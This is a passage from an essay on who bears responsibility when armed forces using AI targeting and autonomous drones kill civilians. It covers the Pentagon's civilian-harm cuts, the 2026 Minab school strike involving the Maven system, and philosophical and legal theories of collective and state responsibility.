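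By February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives (the inspector general's counts differ) and partly completed the rest. Progress was slow because hiring dragged and the steering committee did not say which office was responsible for which action until December 2024, when it still assigned some actions to "combatant commands" in general. One official called the data in the tracking tool incomplete and inaccurate. More seriously, nobody had settled how to tell whether the plan was working. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, recommended measuring the plan's effect, but the department declined. So there is no good evidence on whether the plan reduced civilian deaths, only on whether the department did what the plan required.

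The department then reversed course. In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the army each proposed closing or shrinking the Center, and the army also wanted to scrap the plan and the policy. Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that officials told staff in March that their offices would close. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center. The army stopped paying for the database, which was due to enter use that October, and the steering committee never met again. The Center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept (2026), though ProPublica puts its staff at about 30.

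By April 2026, though, the defence secretary had still not announced a decision on any of the proposals. Commands had acted on the decision they expected. One had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025, about a month after the proposals, and another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. Under the second test, it is hard to identify an act of the force here, because no one with the authority to end the plan ended it. But the force's actual policy changed within weeks, far faster than the 2022 plan had taken effect.

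The under secretary for policy told the inspector general that the department was complying with the law because it had named the senior official and the Center still had full-time staff. Reviews of both the Center and the policy were under way, the under secretary added, and both needed to reflect the current leadership's priorities. A new government is entitled to change such a policy, and undoing a correction isn't irresponsible if something as good replaces it. The inspector general asked for a plan showing how the department would meet its legal duties with fewer people and tools, but the under secretary saw no need for one. Officers at the Joint Staff and the commands had meanwhile warned that the cuts would raise the risk of hitting the wrong targets. Under the third test, those warnings would count against any later claim that the department was unable to act.

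Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the annual account Congress requires still appeared, and that in it the department accepted responsibility for those deaths, which occurred in Yemen in 2025. The force can still acknowledge whom it killed, at least when outsiders have already documented the strikes, but it has lost much of the staff whose job was to prevent similar deaths in later strikes.

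### The school in Minab

The most recent well-documented case involves AI that proposes targets for people to approve. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

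#### How a school stayed on the target list

The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, whose other buildings stand on the same block. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in an intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing problems with it in 2020.

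The US intelligence services failed in much the same way before September 2001. On this account, the force could not recognise the reason against the strike, at least by the time the staff drew up the list.

Anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency" in the rush to supply targets (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays that the warnings were alerts built into the software for preparing targets. The Pentagon has not published its own account.

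Both accounts may be true. Perhaps nobody who approved the strike had seen the analyst's note, and so didn't know about the school, but they had all been told that the records were old, and old records can make a school look like a naval base. A commander who accepts old records for a thousand targets accepts that some will be wrong without knowing which. This is the same kind of choice as launching a drone with a known error rate, except that nobody seems to have estimated the rate for the Minab strike.

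Checking the sites would have been feasible. If comparing one site with a recent satellite image takes 20 minutes, 42 analysts could check a thousand sites in one eight-hour shift. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

#### What the AI contributed

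The role of the software is disputed. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and supports decisions, to identify its top targets in Iran (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to The Decoder, Maven had Anthropic's Claude model built into it and suggested about a thousand targets on the first day. Bloomberg's sources, cited by EconoTimes, say that Maven recommended the school site and that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much.

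Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* places the blame on people. Reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new images with old ones, though public sources did show a school there. Petraeus, long retired, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding.

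The two sides disagree more about blame than about facts. In both accounts, the error was in the record before Maven processed it, and a person approved the strike. Maven made targeting faster. Bloomberg reported that drawing up target lists, which had taken hours in earlier conflicts, now took minutes. Those hours had also given people a chance to ask when the picture was taken, and the force doesn't appear to have replaced that chance. The case fits well with Wood's concern that a system that makes recommendations can threaten control more than a weapon that fires by itself.

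Bloomberg also reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, and linked their absence to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. This does not establish that the cuts caused the strike, because nobody knows whether the specialists would have got to this building among a thousand. But studying the civilian surroundings of targets was one of the jobs the 2022 plan had created.

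#### What the force did next

The military completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, and they indicated that the United States was responsible, according to CNN's sources. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the available imagery and intelligence. A general from outside Central Command led a separate investigation, which the Pentagon announced in March, and submitted findings in April. Central Command kept the findings, and only a handful of its officers could see what the investigation's interviews had revealed, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

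The official explanation is that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of missteps. The need for more time is plausible, given the age of the database. It is harder to accept that the investigation had to replace the third stage, since one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time, and an inquiry into fault is a slow way for planners to learn which of their records are unreliable.

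CNN's sources also said that the year before, the Defense Intelligence Agency had carried out a third-stage review of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without waiting for a request. Its assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear capabilities. The White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source said senior leaders didn't want this to happen again, which, if true, means the force closed a review channel because it had worked as intended.

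The Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, day 237, and Bloomberg had reported that senior officials meant to hold them until after the midterm elections. Nothing seems to have been published in the month after the elections either.

Central Command may have corrected its records in March without announcing it. The publicly visible changes point towards more automation. The Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents after the Los Angeles Times report, and The Intercept describes an AI assistant meant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to check. That would probably have flagged this school. It would address the unlinked database but do much less about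 the other reported failure, because commanders in a hurry could bypass a new alert just as they bypassed the old ones.

### How far four cases reach

None of these cases involves a weapon that searched for people and attacked them without human approval. The Patriot comes nearest, but it was built to shoot at aircraft and missiles. In Minab, the missiles went where people had sent them. The cases are therefore evidence about the third test, whether a force notices reasons and acts on them. They are much weaker evidence about the fourth, because a corrected target list doesn't show whether the same correction would have reached a fleet of drones.

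The four cases are also unrepresentative. Each became well known because someone outside the chain of command, whether the UN, an allied government, Congress or reporters, kept asking about it. The sample therefore leaves out errors that nobody pursued, which makes armed forces look more responsive than they are. It also leaves out unreported corrections, such as a unit narrowing its search area after a near miss. All four cases centre on American-led operations. The United States publishes directives and has an inspector general who criticises it in public. A force with neither might be much better or much worse at correcting itself, and outsiders couldn't tell. The four cases therefore can't show how often armed forces correct themselves.

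These cases can rule out two general claims: that a military bureaucracy can't respond to a moral reason, and that responding once is enough. In Afghanistan, a military bureaucracy did respond within two months of Granai, and deaths fell where the new rule applied. But the same military had dismantled much of its civilian-harm programme by the time it attacked Minab. Responsiveness seems to depend on particular procedures and the people who staff them, and to last only as long as they are funded. An assessment of that force made in 2024 would have been out of date by the following summer.

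These timings suggest caution about weapons that act faster than crews do. McChrystal's 59 days was quick compared with the other cases, but at the 40 engagements a day assumed earlier, a drone fleet would make 2,360 engagements in that time. Early evidence on whether better software reduces the need for correction isn't encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed the first American uses of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that the software reduced it. The software may not have caused the rise, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed. To separate these effects, a force would have to record, for every strike, what the software recommended, what the staff changed and whom the strike killed. The database that the army stopped funding in 2025 was meant to hold standardised reports of those deaths.

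## Who is responsible when a force passes or fails

Suppose an evaluator has applied the four tests to a force whose drone bombed a column of surrendering soldiers. The results narrow down who may be responsible for the deaths, but don't settle it. If the force passed, it may itself be responsible, along with some of its people. If it failed, the evaluator has to consider who else might be responsible, and there may be nobody.

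### When the force passes

Passing the tests doesn't clear the people in the force. List holds that members are responsible for what a group agent does only to the extent that they played one of three roles:

- an enacting role, as a manager, official or representative who acts knowingly, willingly and without coercion
- an authorising role, for example as a director, owner or regulator
- an organisational-design role, for example as a founder or policy maker

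The officer who launches a drone, knowing what it does, has an enacting role. The officials who approved the drone for use have an authorising role, and the staff who wrote the launch rules have a design role. Merely contributing to a strike doesn't make someone responsible for it. For example, a clerk who forwards a trial report without knowing it was falsified helps to cause the strike but isn't responsible for it.

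List thinks the combined responsibility of all these people can still fall short of the harm. His example, borrowed from Pettit, is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left port with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized off the Belgian coast, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge, and the captain couldn't see them from there. The company's captains had asked for a warning light, but managers had dismissed the idea. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against it collapsed because English law at the time could convict a company only through a guilty senior manager. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible, with penalties on its assets or its permission to operate, might have avoided the gap.

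Under an act Parliament passed in 2007, a British organisation can be guilty of manslaughter because of the way its managers run it. The act covers the Ministry of Defence but exempts operations in which troops face attack, preparation for those operations, and hazardous training, so it does not apply to an army at war.

An armed force can end up in the ferry company's position without anyone being sloppy. In the fourth test, a force made about 23 wrong engagements before it corrected its drones, partly because it waited for three reports before opening a review. Suppose a colonel set that threshold years ago, when the force flew a handful of drones and most reports were false alarms. The procurement staff later bought hundreds more on orders, and the duty officers followed the rule by logging each report and waiting for the third. All of them acted reasonably. Only someone who compared the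 threshold with the new pace of operations would have seen the danger. The force had both figures and the staff to compare them, so it could have known, although no one had been asked to make the comparison.

If the force had a post with the duty to order the comparison, the general who neglected that duty is responsible. So a force that assigns its duties carefully will leave fewer harms for which it alone is responsible. But no force can assign every duty in advance, and when nobody had the job of looking at the whole, the force itself is still responsible on List's account.

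Judgements that no member shares, such as the targeting board's approval of a strike that every officer opposed, are a less convincing case. Collins (2018), in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, follows Pettit in placing the blame for them on the group. But members who are present when the conclusion is reached can object, and if they keep quiet they are surely to blame as well. The argument works better for a headquarters where separate sections settle the premises and never see the result.

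#### Transferring responsibility from the drone

List would let society permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility, which may need to be backed by assets, guarantees or insurance. Otherwise people could make risky decisions through a machine and then escape blame by saying "the algorithm did it". If society wants to use a system that can't realistically be made fit to be held responsible, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm the system does, even if nobody was at fault.

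No present drone is fit to be held responsible, so a force that wants to fly one would have to take on the responsibility itself. List holds that organisations, too, should be permitted to operate in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible. Together, these conditions rule out drone use by a force that fails the third test. Such a force can promise to answer for its drones, and its government can pay when they go wrong, but neither step gives the responsibility to anyone who can bear it.

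The scheme also assumes a regulator that can refuse a licence. The state regulates companies, but an armed force is part of the state, and the ministry that would issue the licence is usually the one that wants the drones. A legislature or a court would be closer to the regulator List describes.

### When the force fails

Who is left depends on which test the force fails.

| What the force lacks | What the force may still be responsible for | Where to look among individuals |
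|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and aims of its own | Nothing as a single agent | The leader who decides, or each headquarters taken separately |
| A strike that counts as its act | Carelessness that made the strike possible | Whoever launched the weapon, and whoever left it within reach |
| The ability to recognise the reason against the strike | Causing the deaths, without blame | The people who built or kept the structure |
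| A weapon that follows its reasons | Fielding the weapon, and the risk that this created | Those who approved it, and a commander who launched it without asking how it behaves |

The hardest case is a force that cannot recognise reasons. Collins distinguishes causal responsibility, which a storm can have for a fallen power line, from moral responsibility, which makes an agent liable to praise or blame, and from prospective responsibility, a duty to do something in future. Collins argues that we cannot hold a collective morally responsible if its procedure gives its members no way to present moral reasons to it. The force that sent villagers' warnings to a dead mailbox is in this position, at least for those warnings.

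The force may not even have a duty to repair the mailbox. Collins thinks only something that can make decisions by moral reasoning can have duties, and a force that can't take in the reason for the repair can't decide on it that way. If so, "the army must fix this" has to mean that particular people must fix it. Collins allows that members may be obliged to do what they can to make their collective able to meet its obligations.

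Suppose that, to save eleven posts, a general closed the unit that read villagers' warnings, remarking that villagers mostly sent rumours. The general could foresee that some warnings would be true, though not which ones, and is responsible for the risk that these would go unread. Three years later a colonel discovers that nobody reads the warnings, but has no money to staff the unit. Nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do, so the colonel isn't obliged to reopen the unit, but can report the problem in writing and decline to launch drones over villages until somebody solves it. A colonel who does neither helps keep the structure as it is. A lieutenant who arrived last month and assumes that someone reads the warnings has done nothing wrong.

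The general's decision may also make the force responsible. If the staff considered what the closure would mean for villagers and the force approved it anyway, the force chose to lose the ability and is responsible for what followed, as the drunk driver is for the crash.

Sometimes nobody is left to hold responsible, because the builders are dead and the people who kept the structure had no way of knowing. Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, would appoint someone to answer for the harm only under certain conditions. These include that the gap is unavoidable or there are reasons to permit it, that there are reasons to call on that particular person, and that the good the appointment would serve cannot be achieved another way. The dead mailbox fails the first condition, since the force could have avoided the gap by reading the messages sent there. And if a state fund can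 compensate the families, they gain nothing more from making the lieutenant answer for the deaths.

### Does the force add anything?

Many critics think the search for who is responsible should have stayed with individuals. Isaac Taylor argued in 2021 that group agents might close the responsibility gap, but was more doubtful in a later article, *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*. Taylor concludes that the models of collective responsibility examined in it either don't apply to AI cases or provide a kind of responsibility that doesn't solve the problems a gap causes.

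How far this is true depends on the harm in question. On Sparrow's account, one harm is that bereaved families have nobody who can give them a reason for the deaths. A force that passes the third test can give reasons, and probably better ones than any single officer, since it has the settings, the trial reports and the orders. It can also change what it does next. But a better-documented explanation will not satisfy a father who wants the person who killed his son to be sorry, and in his case Taylor seems to be right.

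Wood replies that people are almost always plainly responsible for the decision to deploy such weapons, and extends this responsibility to everything that follows from that decision. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* likewise disputes that there will always be gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes. Wood is surely right about the decision to deploy, since people make it, but the extension to everything that follows is harder to accept. If a contractor has falsified the trials, a commander who relied on them is responsible for launching the drone but hardly for the fault that the trials should have revealed. Himmelreich's view, that the commander answers for the risk but not for each particular bombing, is easier to defend.

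#### Miller's drone crew

Miller (2025) also rejects any responsibility beyond that of individuals, but doesn't single out one commander. In Miller's example, a soldier reports that a man some distance away seems to be burying a bomb. A drone flies over and sends back close-up video. Members of the drone's crew study it and correctly judge that he is laying a bomb, their commander gives the order to fire, and the operator fires.

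This is a joint action. Each person does their own part, believing that together they will achieve an end that each has only because the others have it. Each is responsible for their own contribution and also, jointly with the others, for the man's death. The person who studied the video is as much a participant as the person who fired, because identifying the man counts as an action.

Miller separates moral responsibility from institutional responsibility, which depends on the roles the force has set up. The force's rules might make the commander alone answerable for the strike. Miller argues there is a case for making analysts, operators and commanders jointly answerable, at least for very bad outcomes they could have avoided. Since an institution creates its own roles, it can close some responsibility gaps by redesigning those roles.

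Now suppose the man is a farmer clearing an irrigation ditch, and software has replaced the people who studied the video. Miller thinks that machines cannot perform joint actions, so no one in the crew made the judgement that led to the farmer's death. Those who deployed the software are responsible if they knew or should have known that it was unpredictable, and its designers and manufacturers may share the responsibility. Miller would prohibit weapons that no human can override and allow supervised ones only under strict conditions.

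An evaluator who follows Miller and one who follows List will collect much the same evidence about who knew what and who relied on whom, but they will disagree about old mistakes. Suppose the farmer dies because of a rule that the force adopted twenty years ago, and everyone who wrote or approved it is dead. On Miller's account, the officers now serving are responsible for correcting the rule, but not for having adopted it. On List's account, the force itself adopted the rule and still exists. If the chief of staff apologises on behalf of the army, List can take the apology literally, while Miller has to treat it as an acknowledgement of what other people did.

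### Sharing out the consequences

Most of these writers try to establish who is responsible before asking what should happen to them. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, starts with the second question. On this view, people are responsible when an institution fairly assigns them responsibility, much as a tax system assigns how much each person owes.

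Smith gives the example of a drone that enters a room ahead of a team of soldiers, classifies the person inside as a fighter in a split second, and kills them. The drone relies on radar and laser data that the commander can't easily interpret, and it acts too fast for anyone to intervene, so it would be unfair to hold the commander fully responsible. Drones will also influence what soldiers perceive and what they think they can do, so judging only the soldier's choice ignores the people who shaped that choice.

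Smith therefore splits responsibility into criminal liability, civil liability, damage to a career, and public disapproval, and assigns these to different parties. The firm that designed the drone might compensate the victims while the commander loses a promotion. To find a fair division, Smith borrows John Rawls's veil of ignorance and asks what rules we would choose if we didn't know which place in the system we would occupy. Someone who might turn out to be a general would like a rule that protects generals, but because they might equally be a young lieutenant, they would insist that the people who bought and tested the drone share the risk. Nobody would exempt the lieutenant altogether, because the others would then bear the consequences of the lieutenant's carelessness.

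Smith's veil covers only positions within the system that produces and uses the weapons. Including the people under the drones would change the result, because anyone who might turn out to be the farmer's widow would want quick compensation from a body with money and would care less about which officer missed a promotion.

It is also doubtful that all four consequences can be justified without fault. A commander can reasonably lose a post because of bad results, as football managers do, and a firm can reasonably have to pay damages for a harm it could not have foreseen. But prison condemns the prisoner, and a fair procedure for choosing whom to condemn doesn't make that person guilty. Harsher consequences depend more on the questions about fault that Smith wants to postpone.

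Smith's approach reaches people whom the others easily miss. Smith teaches ethics to future officers, who learn that they must prevent war crimes. Smith has also seen the computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics, and that indirectly influence doctrine and what the forces buy. These simulations contain no civilians. An inquiry into a later strike would probably never reach the consultants, but a rule that made them bear a share of the cost would give them a reason to add civilians.

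### Does blaming the force protect individuals?

Velasquez worried that guilty people would hide behind the organisation. *A Moral Bind* (Chomanski 2023) gives reasons to think that armed forces would let them. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard had proposed, for non-lethal weapons only, a "moral gambit" in which people who design or use an autonomous weapon accept responsibility in advance for whatever it unpredictably does. Chomanski imagines an official called Jay who takes this gamble and loses, and asks what would happen to Jay.

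When a force fails, its members will probably face very little punishment. After the Kabul strike of August 2021, the Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake, but its investigation found no violation of law and left any discipline to commanders. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, agreed. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American military justice depended heavily on soldiers' own accounts, and that commanders decided whether a case went to trial even when their own conduct might come into question. Congress has since changed part of this system, and since December 2023 independent military prosecutors have decided whether to bring charges of murder or manslaughter. But they can act only on the cases that reach them, and the first account of a strike still usually comes from the people who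 carried it out.

A force can also protect itself by blaming a few individuals. Courts martial convicted eleven American soldiers over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and no officer went to prison. Both a force and its members can be responsible, and finding one responsible should not reduce the responsibility of the other. An inquiry should therefore reach separate findings on what the force got wrong and on what each person in an enacting, authorising or design role did. An inquiry that concludes that "systems failed" without naming the posts involved has probably protected someone.

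Chomanski sees a different danger if accountability does work. People who expect blame for harmful launches, but not for harmful delays, will delay too often. Critics say the same of the US Food and Drug Administration. Its staff were once ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews took two and a half years on average, but a supervisor refused to sign because an early approval would look bad if anything went wrong. In war, a headquarters might hold back a drone that could have stopped a rocket attack on a village, because the villagers' deaths would be blamed on the enemy and a drone's mistake on the headquarters.

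The comparison has limits, as Chomanski admits, since armed forces exist partly to do harm and may tolerate more risk than a drug regulator. A force can reduce the danger by reviewing a sample of refused launches along with the strikes that went wrong. It can also follow civil aviation, where pilots who promptly report their own mistakes often avoid a penalty unless they acted deliberately or committed a crime. Under such a rule, a crew would have less reason to hide a near miss that reveals a fault shared by every drone.

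### State responsibility without group minds

Lawyers can hold a state responsible for its army without deciding whether the army is an agent. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin (2022) explains that international law treats the armed forces as an organ of the state, so whatever they do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier intended harm or was at fault.

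State responsibility requires human conduct, because a state can act only through people. Some lawyers think this requirement is easily met when armed forces use AI. Boutin thinks that needs an argument, since an operator with no real influence over a weapon may have done nothing that caused the violation. Boutin instead looks to the earlier decisions of the people who deployed the weapon and set its limits, and concludes that there is no responsibility gap at the level of the state.

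A state can also be responsible before anyone gets hurt. If it buys targeting software without a legal review to check that the software can comply with the law of war, it may already have breached its obligations. Boutin holds that neither secrecy nor the complexity of the software is an excuse.

The Democratic Republic of Congo sued Uganda in 1999 over the conduct of Ugandan troops on its territory. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the soldiers' conduct was attributable to Uganda, whether or not they had disobeyed orders, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. The law can therefore produce a payment without any theory of group minds, but this award took nearly 23 years and came only because a government pursued the claim. Villagers whose own government has no interest in their case can rarely bring a claim themselves.

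State responsibility also leaves a gap, because a state owes nothing under these rules if its forces do harm without breaking the law. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks the law. Strict liability would cover such cases, but Boutin points out that states would have to adopt new rules. State responsibility also cannot replace the four tests, because a state owes the same reparation whether its force reads every warning or none.

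### What holding an army to account involves

A state that has committed a wrong must repair the damage, stop the wrongful conduct, and, where appropriate, guarantee that it won't happen again. For a force with autonomous weapons, these duties mean compensation, loss of authority to use the weapon, and reform.

Compensation matters to victims but puts little pressure on the force. Suppose each of the 23 wrong engagements kills one person, each family receives $50,000, and a drone costs $25,000. Even if the force pays from its drone budget, it loses the price of 46 drones in a period when it launches 1,160, which adds about 4 per cent to its drone costs. If the treasury pays, the force loses nothing. A force might also treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians.

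Losing the weapon hurts a force more than a fine does, and fits List's idea of penalising an organisation through its permission to operate. A minister or legislature could withdraw the force's authority to launch drones without a person confirming each target, and restore it once the force shows, for example, that a villager's warning reaches the duty officer within five minutes. Withdrawing the authority also reduces the danger, which a fine does not.

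A force that can recognise reasons can rewrite its own rules after an error. If it can't recognise reasons, it can't understand an order to reform, so the order has to go to people who have a role in designing the force, such as ministers or legislators.

This also affects people who did nothing wrong. Soldiers who lose their drones may have to clear a road on foot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* reports the objection that collective responsibility violates principles of individual responsibility and fairness. Part of the reply is that a burden is not always a punishment. When a city takes its buses off the road because of faulty brakes, the drivers suffer, but nobody has accused them of anything. This reply applies to the loss of a dangerous weapon, but not to measures meant to express blame.

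Miller suggests a way to limit the harm when the purpose is to assign blame. An institution or unit could be criminally liable for something its members did jointly, but for this purpose it would include only the members who were at fault, including those who failed to report what they knew. Each person's punishment could then depend on their contribution.

Governments have not always drawn the boundary so carefully. In 1995 Canada disbanded its Airborne Regiment after some of its soldiers had tortured a Somali teenager to death in 1993, although most of the regiment had played no part. In 2020 an Australian inquiry reported credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. The chief of the defence force wanted to revoke a citation held by more than 3,000 people who had served in the task group, but the government overruled him. In 2024 the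 defence minister kept the citation and instead withdrew medals from a small number of officers who had held command. The inquiry had found no evidence that such commanders knew of the killings, but it held them morally responsible for what happened under their command.
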